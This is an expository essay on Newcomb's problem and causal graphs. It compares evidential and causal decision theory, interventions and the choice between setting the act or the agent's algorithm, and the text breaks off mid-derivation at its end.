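# Causal graphs for decision problems with predictors: the agent's algorithm as a cause of the prediction

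## Newcomb's problem and how to read a causal graph

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choices will lead to. In most of its problems, the uncertain part of the world does not depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. The roll of a die, for example, is unaffected by predictions of how a gambler will bet. In a smaller group of problems, a predictor has forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs according to that forecast. The choice is then evidence about something it does not influence, and the two best-known decision theories recommend opposite choices. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969.

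An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and nobody can change the contents now. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and wants only to leave with as much money as possible.

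| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% comes from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that Nozick gave no figure.

A predictor that is "right 99% of the time" has to be right 99% of the time about each kind of agent. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two boxes for everybody is 99% accurate overall, but the people who take one box never find a million in it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) therefore requires the same accuracy among agents who take one box as among agents who take both. Neal adds that nothing the agent knows about itself, such as a first inclination towards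 one box, should change its estimate of that accuracy. The agent also gets ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking could have influenced the forecast.

### Two arguments and two theories

The case for one box rests on what each choice indicates. If the agent takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it and the million is there. If the agent takes both, the predictor very probably foresaw that, and the opaque box is empty. Weighting the payoffs in the table by these probabilities gives:

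- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Taking one box would still be better with a much less accurate predictor. The two sums are equal at an accuracy of 50.05%, and taking one box gives the larger sum at any accuracy above that.

The case for taking both boxes is that the contents are already settled. If the million is there, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not there, the agent gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows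 without looking at the signal what a fully informed adviser would recommend.

The first calculation, which favours taking one box, follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Under EDT, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Conditioning means calculating probabilities as if one had learned the value of a variable, in this case whether the agent takes one box or both.

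Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what its act would cause. The act does not affect the forecast, so the agent assigns the same probability q to a one-box forecast whichever act it considers. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for any q, so the agent does not need to know q.

Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between maximising expected utility and choosing the dominant option, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing an idea of Robert Stalnaker's, recast it as a conflict between two kinds of expected utility. In their version, both sides maximise expected utility but disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating it.

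One-boxers argue that agents who take one box almost always leave with a million, while agents who take both almost never do. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options. Schwarz compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy, but not because of the ticket they bought. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

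### Nodes, arrows and common causes

A causal graph is a way of writing down what influences what. Each node stands for a variable, something that can take one of several values, such as whether there is a storm or which boxes the agent takes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second: changing the first, while holding the other variables in the graph still, can change the second. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. The nodes one can reach from it by following arrows forwards are its descendants. No route along the arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. ("Direct" is relative to the graph. Add a node halfway along an arrow, and a direct cause becomes an indirect one.)

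A stock example, due to Richard Jeffrey, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm:

BAROMETER ← PRESSURE → STORM

There is no arrow between the barometer and the storm, because neither affects the other. To put numbers on the graph, one gives each variable a probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of these pieces, with the upright bar read as "given":

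P(pressure, barometer, storm) = P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

This factorisation of the joint probability is equivalent to the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's parents, only its descendants can give us further information about it. For example, someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more from the barometer about whether a storm is coming.

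Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats a graph as shorthand for a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes a variable from its parents and an error term, which stands for every influence the graph omits. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition holds if the error terms are independent of one another. If two variables share a cause that the graph omits, their error terms are not independent, which can be fixed by adding the missing cause as a node. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often draw the diagram but never specify the equations, so the diagram helps intuition but is a poor basis for a proof.

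The condition fails for some paired measurements in quantum physics and for variables that overlap by definition. For example, two totals that share an item tend to move together, though neither causes the other.

Outside such cases, the Markov condition's factorisation makes two variables independent if neither has a causal path to the other and no third variable has causal paths to both. So if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. Hans Reichenbach stated a version of this principle in a 1956 book. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated because the predictor is accurate. The prediction comes first, so the act does not cause it. The agent never learns what the prediction was, so the prediction does not cause the act either. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, concedes that the identity of the common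 cause may be unclear, "but it must exist".

### Watching a barometer and forcing one

Suppose the pressure drops on 20% of days. The barometer, a poor one, falls on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others. A storm follows 90% of the drops in pressure and occurs on 10% of the other days.

Somebody sees that the barometer has fallen. It falls on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days. On 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 17% of days, it falls and a storm follows. The probability of a storm given that the barometer has fallen is therefore 17/26, or about 65%. If it has not fallen, the same method gives about 12%. The reading is evidence about the pressure, and therefore about the storm.

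Now somebody draws the mercury down by hand. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(BAROMETER = falls). An intervention sets a variable from outside, removes the arrows into it and leaves its causes as they were. This deletes P(barometer | pressure) from the factorisation and keeps the other two factors. The probability of a storm is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. It is also 26% if somebody holds the mercury up, so a barometer reading set by hand gives no evidence about the weather.

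The direction of the arrows matters for intervening, though not for conditioning. The graph BAROMETER → PRESSURE → STORM fits the same probabilities as the true one, so conditioning in it gives the same 65% and 12%. But intervening in it leads to the false conclusion that pushing down the mercury brings storms. A graph that reproduces the probabilities is a Bayesian network, and it is a causal graph only if every arrow also stands for a cause. MacDermott and colleagues first draw Newcomb's problem as a plain Bayesian network, in which the arrow from act to prediction records only a correlation. That graph is good enough for EDT, but CDT requires a causal one.

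The two theories give different results when a choice replaces the barometer. The percentages above come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), about a woman named Cheryl who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it also tends to give her migraines. The bananas do not cause the migraines. Eating a banana is worth 1 unit to her, and a migraine is worth −20.

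If Cheryl conditions on her act, her chance of migraine given that she eats the banana is 65%, so eating it is worth about −12, while going without is worth about −2.4. If she treats her act as an intervention, the chance of migraine is 26% either way, so eating the banana is worth −4.2 and going without is worth −5.2. Under EDT, at least in its simplest form, she therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, and many philosophers count that against the theory.

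Newcomb's problem has the same structure, in that a small sure gain is correlated with a large loss that it does not cause. Yet Sjölander describes a similar medical case, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, as relatively uncontroversial, and Newcomb's problem as far more controversial. One difference is that the common cause in Cheryl's case is a shortage of potassium, while in Newcomb's problem it is whatever the predictor found when examining the agent.

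### Drawing the agent's choice

By convention a square node is an act, a diamond is a payoff, and a round node is anything else. Newcomb's problem needs a square for ACT, a circle for PREDICTION and a diamond for PAYOFF:

ACT → PAYOFF ← PREDICTION

The opaque box has no node of its own because the prediction alone determines its contents. The graph is incomplete, since it has no common cause to explain the predictor's success.

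The kind of diagram determines whether there is room for one. In a decision tree, each node is an event, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete way things might go. The lines show order in time, not causation. In an influence diagram, the nodes are variables, as in a causal graph, but there are also arrows into each act from whatever the agent can observe before choosing. The diagram assigns no probabilities to the act, since the agent has yet to decide it.

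Spohn's decision graphs drop the observation arrows and likewise give acts no probabilities. His reason is that an agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires about everything else. Only afterwards does it believe that it will carry out the intention, so that belief plays no part in forming it. A variable with parents needs a probability for each combination of its parents' values, so an act without probabilities cannot have parents. Such a graph therefore has no arrows into ACT, and no common cause of act and prediction, before any calculation begins.

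MacDermott and colleagues use the node shapes of influence diagrams but, unlike those diagrams, assign probabilities to the act, as an outside observer would. The act can then have causes, and the graph can show where the correlation with the prediction comes from. This raises a new question of how the agent's calculation should use those probabilities. An EDT agent ranks its options by E[PAYOFF | ACT = a], and a CDT agent by E[PAYOFF | do(ACT = a)], where E is the expected value.

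The EDT and CDT figures are like the results of two different studies. In the EDT study, a researcher watches many similar agents choose freely and records their winnings. The one-boxers come out $979,000 ahead on average. In the CDT study, the researcher randomly assigns each agent one box or two, using a method the predictor could not foresee, and the two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead.

The randomised experiment overrides whatever in the agent would normally have produced the act. When an agent makes up its own mind, however, its act has a cause inside it. Call that cause the ALGORITHM: whatever in the agent fixes which act it takes in a given situation. If deciding means setting ACT, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If deciding means setting ALGORITHM, and the predictor examined the algorithm, then the decision affects the prediction, and calculating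 by intervention alone can favour taking one box. Two people could therefore agree on every arrow, and agree to choose by intervening, but still take different boxes because they disagree about which node the agent sets. They have to settle that before they can calculate anything.

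## Setting the act: graphs that recommend both boxes

Suppose that deciding means setting ACT. Before calculating anything, one has to give the graph the common cause that it lacked, the thing that explains the predictor's success. MacDermott and colleagues add a predisposition to take one box or two. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, adds the agent's earlier behaviour, and remarks that nothing in his argument depends on which common cause one picks. With ALGORITHM in that place, the graph has four nodes and four arrows:

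ACT ← ALGORITHM → PREDICTION

ACT → PAYOFF ← PREDICTION

The table of winnings fixes PAYOFF once ACT and PREDICTION have values. The probabilities of the other three nodes multiply as before:

P(algorithm, act, prediction) = P(algorithm) × P(act | algorithm) × P(prediction | algorithm)

Suppose half of all agents have a one-boxing algorithm, every agent does what its algorithm determines, and the predictor reads the algorithm correctly 99% of the time. An agent that conditions on taking one box infers that it has a one-boxing algorithm, so the million is 99% likely to be there. This inference runs backwards along the arrow from ALGORITHM to ACT, then forwards along the arrow from ALGORITHM to PREDICTION.

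The intervention do(ACT = one box) removes the arrow from ALGORITHM to ACT, and the factor P(act | algorithm) goes with it. Only P(algorithm) × P(prediction | algorithm) remains. Adding up over the two algorithms, the probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. The sum for do(ACT = two boxes) is the same, because the act no longer appears in it. Other mixtures of agents give other probabilities:

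| Agents with a one-boxing algorithm | Chance that the box is full, after the cut | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | $108,000 | $109,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 90% | 89.2% | $892,000 | $893,000 |

Both boxes are worth $1,000 more in every row. The only arrow still attached to ACT leads to PAYOFF, and all that the act contributes along it is the contents of the clear box. It would obviously be nice to live in the bottom row, but no act moves an agent from one row to another. (Conditioning on the act gives $990,000 and $11,000 in all three rows.)

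### The smoking lesion

Many people came to trust this method because of a case with no predictor in it. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher entertained, without endorsing, the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer at all, and that a genetic condition causes people both to smoke and to get cancer. Philosophers turned this into a decision problem, the smoking lesion. Somebody would enjoy smoking, dreads cancer, and knows for certain that Fisher's hypothesis is true:

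SMOKING ← GENE → CANCER

The problem has the same structure as Cheryl's, with smoking in place of the banana. The person would rather smoke whether or not they have the gene. Cutting the arrow from GENE to SMOKING gives smoking as the answer.

Stern adds the person's hair colour and popularity to the graph, with both smoking and hair colour affecting popularity. After the cut, popularity still depends on smoking, but the gene, the cancer and the hair colour do not. The graph separates what the person can change from what they cannot. For this reason, Stern prefers it to older versions of CDT that rely on the probabilities of statements such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer". Most people have no view on the correct semantics of such statements. In this story, they would smoke because they cannot change their genes.

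Some defenders of EDT reach the same answer without cutting any arrows. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, someone who notices the urge already has the evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking adds no more. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, accepts that this argument handles a number of cases, but it does not handle Newcomb's problem in general. A predictor might forecast both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow through on it. The act is then still evidence about the forecast, even after the agent has noticed everything it can about itself.

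### One rule, two events to condition on

Meek and Glymour argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. On their account, both camps can follow the same principle of rational choice, which is to choose whatever has the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it. They disagree about whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings the act about, and this makes them look as if they follow different principles in the smoking case.

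For this to work, the intervention has to be an event with a node of its own:

INTERVENTION → ACT ← ALGORITHM → PREDICTION

INTERVENTION has one value that forces one-boxing, one that forces two-boxing, and one that leaves ACT to its usual causes. Nothing in the graph causes it, and it directly affects only ACT. Two causes that meet only at a common effect are independent unless someone has learned about the effect in some other way. So INTERVENTION is independent of both ALGORITHM and PREDICTION. An agent that conditions on intervening to take one box does not change the probability it gives to the million, so ordinary conditioning now gives the two-boxer's figures.

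Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that one should condition on all of one's evidence. Somebody who intervenes knows more than that the act is true. They also know that it "has been made true". Huber concludes that this version of CDT is a species of EDT. Applied to Newcomb's problem, his formula for an intervention is:

P(prediction | do(act)) = Σ P(prediction | act, algorithm) × P(algorithm)

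where the sum runs over the possible algorithms. EDT's figure comes from the same sum with P(algorithm | act) as the weights. The whole disagreement, $979,000 one way and $1,000 the other, comes from whether the agent lets its act change its opinion about which algorithm it has.

Pearl holds that every real decision is an intervention. He avoids the name "causal decision theory" (CDT) for his rule because readers might infer from it that some non-causal theory could guide decisions. Spohn's decision graphs have no arrows into ACT, so he has none to cut. He calls the two principles behind these graphs "no probabilities for acts" and "acts are exogenous", meaning that acts have no causes in the model. Isaac Levi's slogan for the first was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn thinks the two principles are part of what defines CDT, at least in the versions that use only ordinary probabilities,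 and he finds the first in nearly all of decision theory outside Richard Jeffrey's evidential version.

Given the two principles, anything that the act does not cause is also probabilistically independent of it. The predictor's record of success therefore never enters the calculation. Yet Spohn himself came to doubt that the principles hold without restriction. He can predict that he will brush his teeth tonight, just as he can predict what other people will do. An agent that plans to let a later act depend on what happens in the meantime has also given that act both causes and probabilities. (Spohn ends up defending one-boxing from within CDT.)

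### When choosing is not intervening

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* that a real choice need not be an intervention in the narrow sense used in causal graphs. Perhaps ALGORITHM completely determines ACT, as in the table above, and the predictor errs only because it cannot read ALGORITHM perfectly. Then nothing could push ACT away from what ALGORITHM fixes, so INTERVENTION would represent nothing. The agent still has a choice to make, unless choosing requires an uncaused will. Schwarz points out that almost nobody thinks robots have one, and robots face decisions too.

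Or perhaps ALGORITHM does not fully determine the act, and random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally send its hand to the wrong box. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention very well, and they do not depend at all on what the agent believes or wants. An agent that conditions on them is calculating the expected value of an involuntary movement.

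We can still do the calculation despite both objections, because we can read do(ACT = a) as supposing that the act happens, even if it never does. But the objections damage Glymour and Meek's reconciliation, which requires that the intervention could occur and that the agent could bring it about by deciding.

Stern accepts that some agents cannot intervene, and he thinks that they should take one box. If a predictor is right in every possible case, and not merely in every case so far, there can be no outside influence on ACT, since it would sometimes make the prediction wrong. He argues that such an agent still has a decision to make because it does not know what it will do, and that in everyday decisions, too, there is already a truth about what one will do in five minutes. On his view, the agent also cannot intervene, and should take one box, if the predictor is right 95% of the time and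 its errors are pure chance, with no hidden cause that the agent could exploit in deciding. One box is then worth $950,000 and both boxes $51,000. The same is true if the predictor fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, because the agent's decision does not cause those errors.

An agent may also be unsure whether it is intervening. In one of Stern's examples, ten of a hundred subjects have temporarily received a free will that the predictor cannot anticipate, and nobody knows who they are. Each subject should be 10% confident that its own decision is an intervention. The natural rule for an agent with confidence c is a weighted average:

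value of a = c × E[PAYOFF | do(ACT = a)] + (1 − c) × E[PAYOFF | ACT = a]

With a 95% accurate predictor, intervening favours taking both boxes by $1,000 and conditioning favours taking one box by $899,000. An agent that is 50% confident in each method should take one box, which comes out $449,000 ahead. If this rule were right, an agent should take both boxes only if c, its confidence in intervening, is above 899/900, or about 99.9%.

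Stern rejects the rule, though, because there are different ways of failing to intervene. His example is a girl named Moriah who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue. An obsession with Halloween also causes yellowish skin, and it gets children ostracised at school. Moriah knows that her intention has nothing to do with iron, but it may well come from an obsession with Halloween. Under the weighted average, her doubt about whether the obsession caused her intention wrongly makes her count fatigue, too, as a reason against the costume.

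His repair gives the intention its own node, between its causes and the act. The agent conditions on the intention within each graph it considers possible, and weights the results by how probable it finds each graph. An arrow from the obsession to the intention then counts in the graphs that contain one, while iron deficiency never counts. For Newcomb's problem, the question is whether ALGORITHM has an arrow to the intention the agent forms while standing before the boxes.

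### Interventions that carry news

Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about something it does not affect. Schwarz gives an example based on a point of Stern's. An agent in the smoking case gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, it has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer, and on the second, both chances are 10%. The two events are independent under either hypothesis. But intervening to smoke raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%, so its probability of cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it does not intervene to smoke, its probability of cancer is 18%. Conditioning on interventions therefore does not remove all non-causal correlations.

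In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern blocks this with a strong condition on what counts as a choice. Immediately before a genuine choice, the agent must have the same chance of choosing each option. The intervention then has the same chance under every hypothesis, so intervening is not evidence for one hypothesis over another. Stern concedes that the condition may look naive to anyone who has taken a course on free will, and he does not commit to it.

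The paper also describes how an interventionist could defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent has no reason to think itself an exception to the predictor's record, so it should be confident that it is not intervening. The two-boxer can accept this and add that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the likely case, in which it is not really choosing, and plan for the unlikely case, in which it is. This position is consistent, but it is odd advice for someone who wants to leave with as much money as possible.

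Schwarz would rather do without interventions. He goes back to a form of CDT due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, in which the agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend on its act. It then averages over them with weights that ignore the act:

value of a = Σ P(K) × E[PAYOFF | ACT = a, K]

In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the opaque box contains the million, and the other is that it is empty. Under either hypothesis, simply conditioning on the act already gives two-boxing a payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing. Schwarz concludes that causal graphs remain useful for spelling out the hypotheses, but that do(ACT) is redundant.

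This formula doesn't use the do-operator, but one still has to judge what the act can affect when choosing the hypotheses. Suppose somebody divides the possibilities into "the predictor is right" (99%) and "the predictor is wrong" (1%). The formula then gives EDT's figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Huber notes that rules of this family can change their recommendation depending on how one divides the states. Lewis's version excludes the right/wrong division because his hypotheses must lie outside the agent's influence, and whether the predictor is right depends partly on which boxes the agent takes.

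### Crystal balls

Everything so far assumes that the predictor's evidence comes from the past. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to crystal balls and time travellers. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as a belief about future events that those events cause. In a graph, this is an arrow from a later event to an earlier one. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem had a crystal ball that was right 99% of the time, the graph would contain ACT → PREDICTION. Setting ACT would not remove that arrow, so an agent that chose by intervening would expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and would take one. Causal decision theorists accept that answer for the crystal ball case, but think the case is a different problem from Newcomb's.

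The agent can also be the one with the crystal ball. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains Hitchcock's method with a smoker in a world where smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

SMOKING → BLACK LUNGS → CANCER

When an oracle has revealed that a smoker's lungs will blacken, Hitchcock has the smoker intervene first and then condition on the revelation. The lungs will be black whatever the smoker does, so smoking can do no further harm, and the smoker may as well enjoy it. If the smoker conditioned first, the revelation would cover only what happens without a choice on their part, and quitting would still look worthwhile.

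Andy Egan's case of the Library of Alexandria works similarly. An agent with a time machine can send fire trucks to save the whole library, or go back to steal a single book before the fire. Hitchcock gives the outcome three values: no books saved, one book, or all of them. The agent knows from history that the library burned, which rules out saving all the books. Egan thinks the agent should steal the single book.

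Stern also discusses a case, due to Nevin Climenhaga, in which intervening is not enough. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. The agent's crystal ball shows its own front door lying flat tomorrow morning. The agent could kick the door down itself, which would hurt a little:

KICK → DOOR ← BURGLAR

If the agent does not kick, the burglar is almost certainly coming. If it kicks, the kick explains the fallen door, and the chance of a burglary drops back to 1 in 1,000. An agent that conditions on both the crystal ball and its intervention will therefore kick down its own door, even though the kick has no effect on the burglar. KICK and BURGLAR are independent causes, but they become correlated once the agent knows their common effect.

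Stern's solution is to treat the foreseen result as an intervention too, which cuts the arrows into DOOR. The agent then believes the door will come down for reasons unconnected with the kick or the burglar, so it doesn't kick.

### Assigning the boxes at random

An agent that did not trust its graph could try to measure the quantity CDT requires, E[PAYOFF | do(ACT = a)]. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring it with a study in which a researcher randomly assigns acts to similar agents.

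If half of these agents have one-boxing algorithms, about half of the opaque boxes will be full in each group. The averages will be near $500,000 and $501,000. The predictor will be right only half of the time, however good it is with agents that nobody interferes with. The difference is also tiny next to the luck of getting a full box. The experiment would need about two million agents in each group before $1,000 amounted to two standard errors. (A researcher who recorded the forecasts could manage with far fewer, since among agents with the same forecast, those assigned both boxes get exactly $1,000 more.)

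The researcher has to be an outsider whose assignments the predictor could not foresee. If the predictor could foresee them, it would fill the boxes to match. The assignment would then cause both ACT and PREDICTION, and the averages would return to about $990,000 and $11,000.

A one-boxer will object to this requirement. The experiment measures what happens to agents whose acts come from a source the predictor did not examine. In Newcomb's problem, no outsider chooses for the agent. The agent's own algorithm makes the choice, and the predictor has examined that algorithm.

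### Two networks or one

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford think that the whole dispute comes from an incomplete description. Benford knew Newcomb and published several papers with him. In *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2010), they consider only the act and the prediction, and write down two ways of relating them:

- "Fearful": P(act, prediction) = P(prediction | act) × P(act)
- "Realist": P(act, prediction) = P(prediction) × P(act)

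In both Bayesian networks, the agent chooses P(act). In the first, the predictor fixes P(prediction | act), and Fearful does best by taking one box for certain, provided the predictor is accurate enough. In the second, the predictor fixes P(prediction), and Realist does best by taking both boxes, whatever P(prediction) is. According to Wolpert and Benford, the two networks are incompatible, and Newcomb's problem can be stated in terms of either but not both, so no principles of rational choice conflict. They add that the paradox would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice.

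Neal replies that the Realist network leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. If the act and the prediction were independent, the predictor would do no better with this agent than if it ignored the agent. Two-boxers don't need to assume independence. The prediction can depend on the act probabilistically without depending on it causally, and a causal decision theorist does not condition on the act when evaluating each option.

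Neal is right about this, and both networks can be derived from the graph that includes ALGORITHM. Averaging over ALGORITHM in the uncut graph gives Fearful's probabilities, in which act and prediction match 99% of the time. Cutting the arrow into ACT before averaging gives Realist's. A single graph therefore fits the story without reducing the predictor's skill. It is still an open question whether an agent making up its mind should calculate with the graph before or after the cut.

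## Setting the algorithm: the graph that recommends one box

An agent can also leave ACT alone and intervene one step earlier. The graph stays the same, and it has two routes from ALGORITHM to PAYOFF:

ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

ALGORITHM → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

No arrows lead into ALGORITHM, so do(ALGORITHM = one-boxing) removes no arrows from the graph, and only the factor P(algorithm) drops out of the joint probability. Setting ALGORITHM therefore changes both what the agent takes and what the predictor forecasts. Each cause comes before its effect, and the graph still has no arrow from ACT to PREDICTION.

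In the Oxford philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett draws this graph twice, once for CDT and once for a theory Barnett calls policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT). The drawings differ only in the position of the rectangle that marks where the agent intervenes, which is around ACT for CDT and around ALGORITHM for PCDT.

As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a CDT agent can use a graph that contains its algorithm. It then cuts the arrow from ALGORITHM to ACT, so the node makes no difference to its choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which discusses a close relative of PCDT, is therefore a little too strong in claiming that a causal decision theorist's model represents all acts as "sourceless" and so has no place for the agent's own decision function.

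The idea of judging dispositions instead of single acts is older than these graphs. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier called a disposition to choose rational if someone who had it could expect to do at least as well as with any other. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's version and defends the result against CDT, but concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either theory. A causal graph adds a way to separate what a disposition causes from what merely tends to accompany it.

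### Policy-based causal decision theory

A complete algorithm assigns an act to every decision problem that an agent might face. Barnett does not compare complete algorithms. All those that prescribe the same act in the present problem, D, count as one value of ALGORITHM. The value π(D, a) means that the agent is of the kind that takes act a in D, so in Newcomb's problem there are only two values to compare. Barnett then requires that the act follow the algorithm without fail:

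P(ACT = a | ALGORITHM = π(D, a)) = 1

Under PCDT, the agent chooses the act with the highest value according to this formula:

value of a = Σ P(payoff | do(ALGORITHM = π(D, a))) × payoff

The sum runs over the possible payoffs. It is the CDT formula with ALGORITHM in place of ACT, but it still gives a value to each act.

Suppose that the predictor reads the algorithm correctly with probability q, whichever algorithm it is. Then:

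- one box: q × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when 1,000,000 × (2q − 1) exceeds 1,000, that is, when q exceeds 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. These calculations don't use the proportion of agents with each algorithm, which an agent that sets ACT needs to work out how likely the box is to be full.

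The threshold is so close to 0.5 because one prize is a thousand times the other. If the ratio were ten to one, the threshold would be 0.55. Neal reports that Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Yet at 60% the one-boxing algorithm is worth $600,000 and the two-boxing algorithm $401,000. Setting ALGORITHM therefore conflicts with Nozick's intuition about the 60% predictor, and anyone drawn to both has to give one up.

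Moving the intervention changes nothing if ALGORITHM affects the payoff only through ACT. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The agent cannot remember whether it preregistered, and gives this a probability of p. Signing up is then worth

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

whichever of the two nodes the agent sets. It should sign up if p is above one half.

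The best plan, looking back, was to preregister and then sign up. A PCDT agent that had probably not preregistered would not sign up just because signing was part of that plan. The value π(D, sign) specifies signing but leaves preregistration as uncertain as before. A critic could define finer values, such as "preregister and sign", and the theory would then recommend signing up however small p was. Barnett replies that an agent able to set whether it had preregistered could not also be unsure whether it had. That seems right for the gym, but it means somebody has to decide what the values of ALGORITHM include before using the formula.

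### When the act slips

Real agents do not always follow their algorithms. Let f be the probability that the agent performs the act the algorithm prescribes, and let r be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts the algorithm's output. Schwarz distinguishes the two corresponding sources of error in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*.

An agent with a one-boxing algorithm finds a full box with probability r, and picks up the extra $1,000 by mistake with probability 1 − f. An agent with a two-boxing algorithm finds a full box with probability 1 − r, and picks up the $1,000 with probability f. So the values are:

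- one-boxing algorithm: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − f)
- two-boxing algorithm: 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000f

The one-boxing algorithm is ahead by

1,000,000(2r − 1) − 1,000(2f − 1)

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.9, the one-boxing algorithm is worth $950,000 + $100 = $950,100, and the two-boxing algorithm is worth $50,000 + $900 = $50,900. The difference is $899,200, and it would be $899,000 if the agent never slipped.

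Slips slightly increase the advantage of the one-boxing algorithm. The predictor has forecast what the algorithm prescribes, so a slip doesn't change what is in the opaque box. A one-boxer that takes both boxes by mistake gets $1,000 more than it would have otherwise, and a two-boxer that takes only the opaque box by mistake gets $1,000 less.

An algorithm could also leave the act to chance on purpose. Sjölander treats this case in an appendix. Let s be the probability with which the algorithm takes both boxes, and let g(s) be the probability that the predictor then forecasts two boxes. The algorithm is worth

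1,000s + 1,000,000(1 − g(s))

Two-boxing more often raises the agent's expected winnings only if each extra percentage point of two-boxing raises the chance of a two-box forecast by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Whether it does depends on how the predictor treats agents that randomise. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely. An algorithm that takes one box 51% of the time then gets the million as often as one that always takes one box, and collects $490 more on average.

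Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while thinking. In another proposal, which Neal credits to Scott Aaronson, the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. Each percentage point of probability on two-boxing then gains the agent $10 and loses $10,000 on average, so the best algorithm always takes one box.

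### Why the figures match EDT's, and when they stop

Without slips, setting ALGORITHM gives exactly the figures that EDT gives. Two equalities produce the match:

E[PAYOFF | ACT = a] = E[PAYOFF | ALGORITHM = π(D, a)]

E[PAYOFF | ALGORITHM = π(D, a)] = E[PAYOFF | do(ALGORITHM = π(D, a))]

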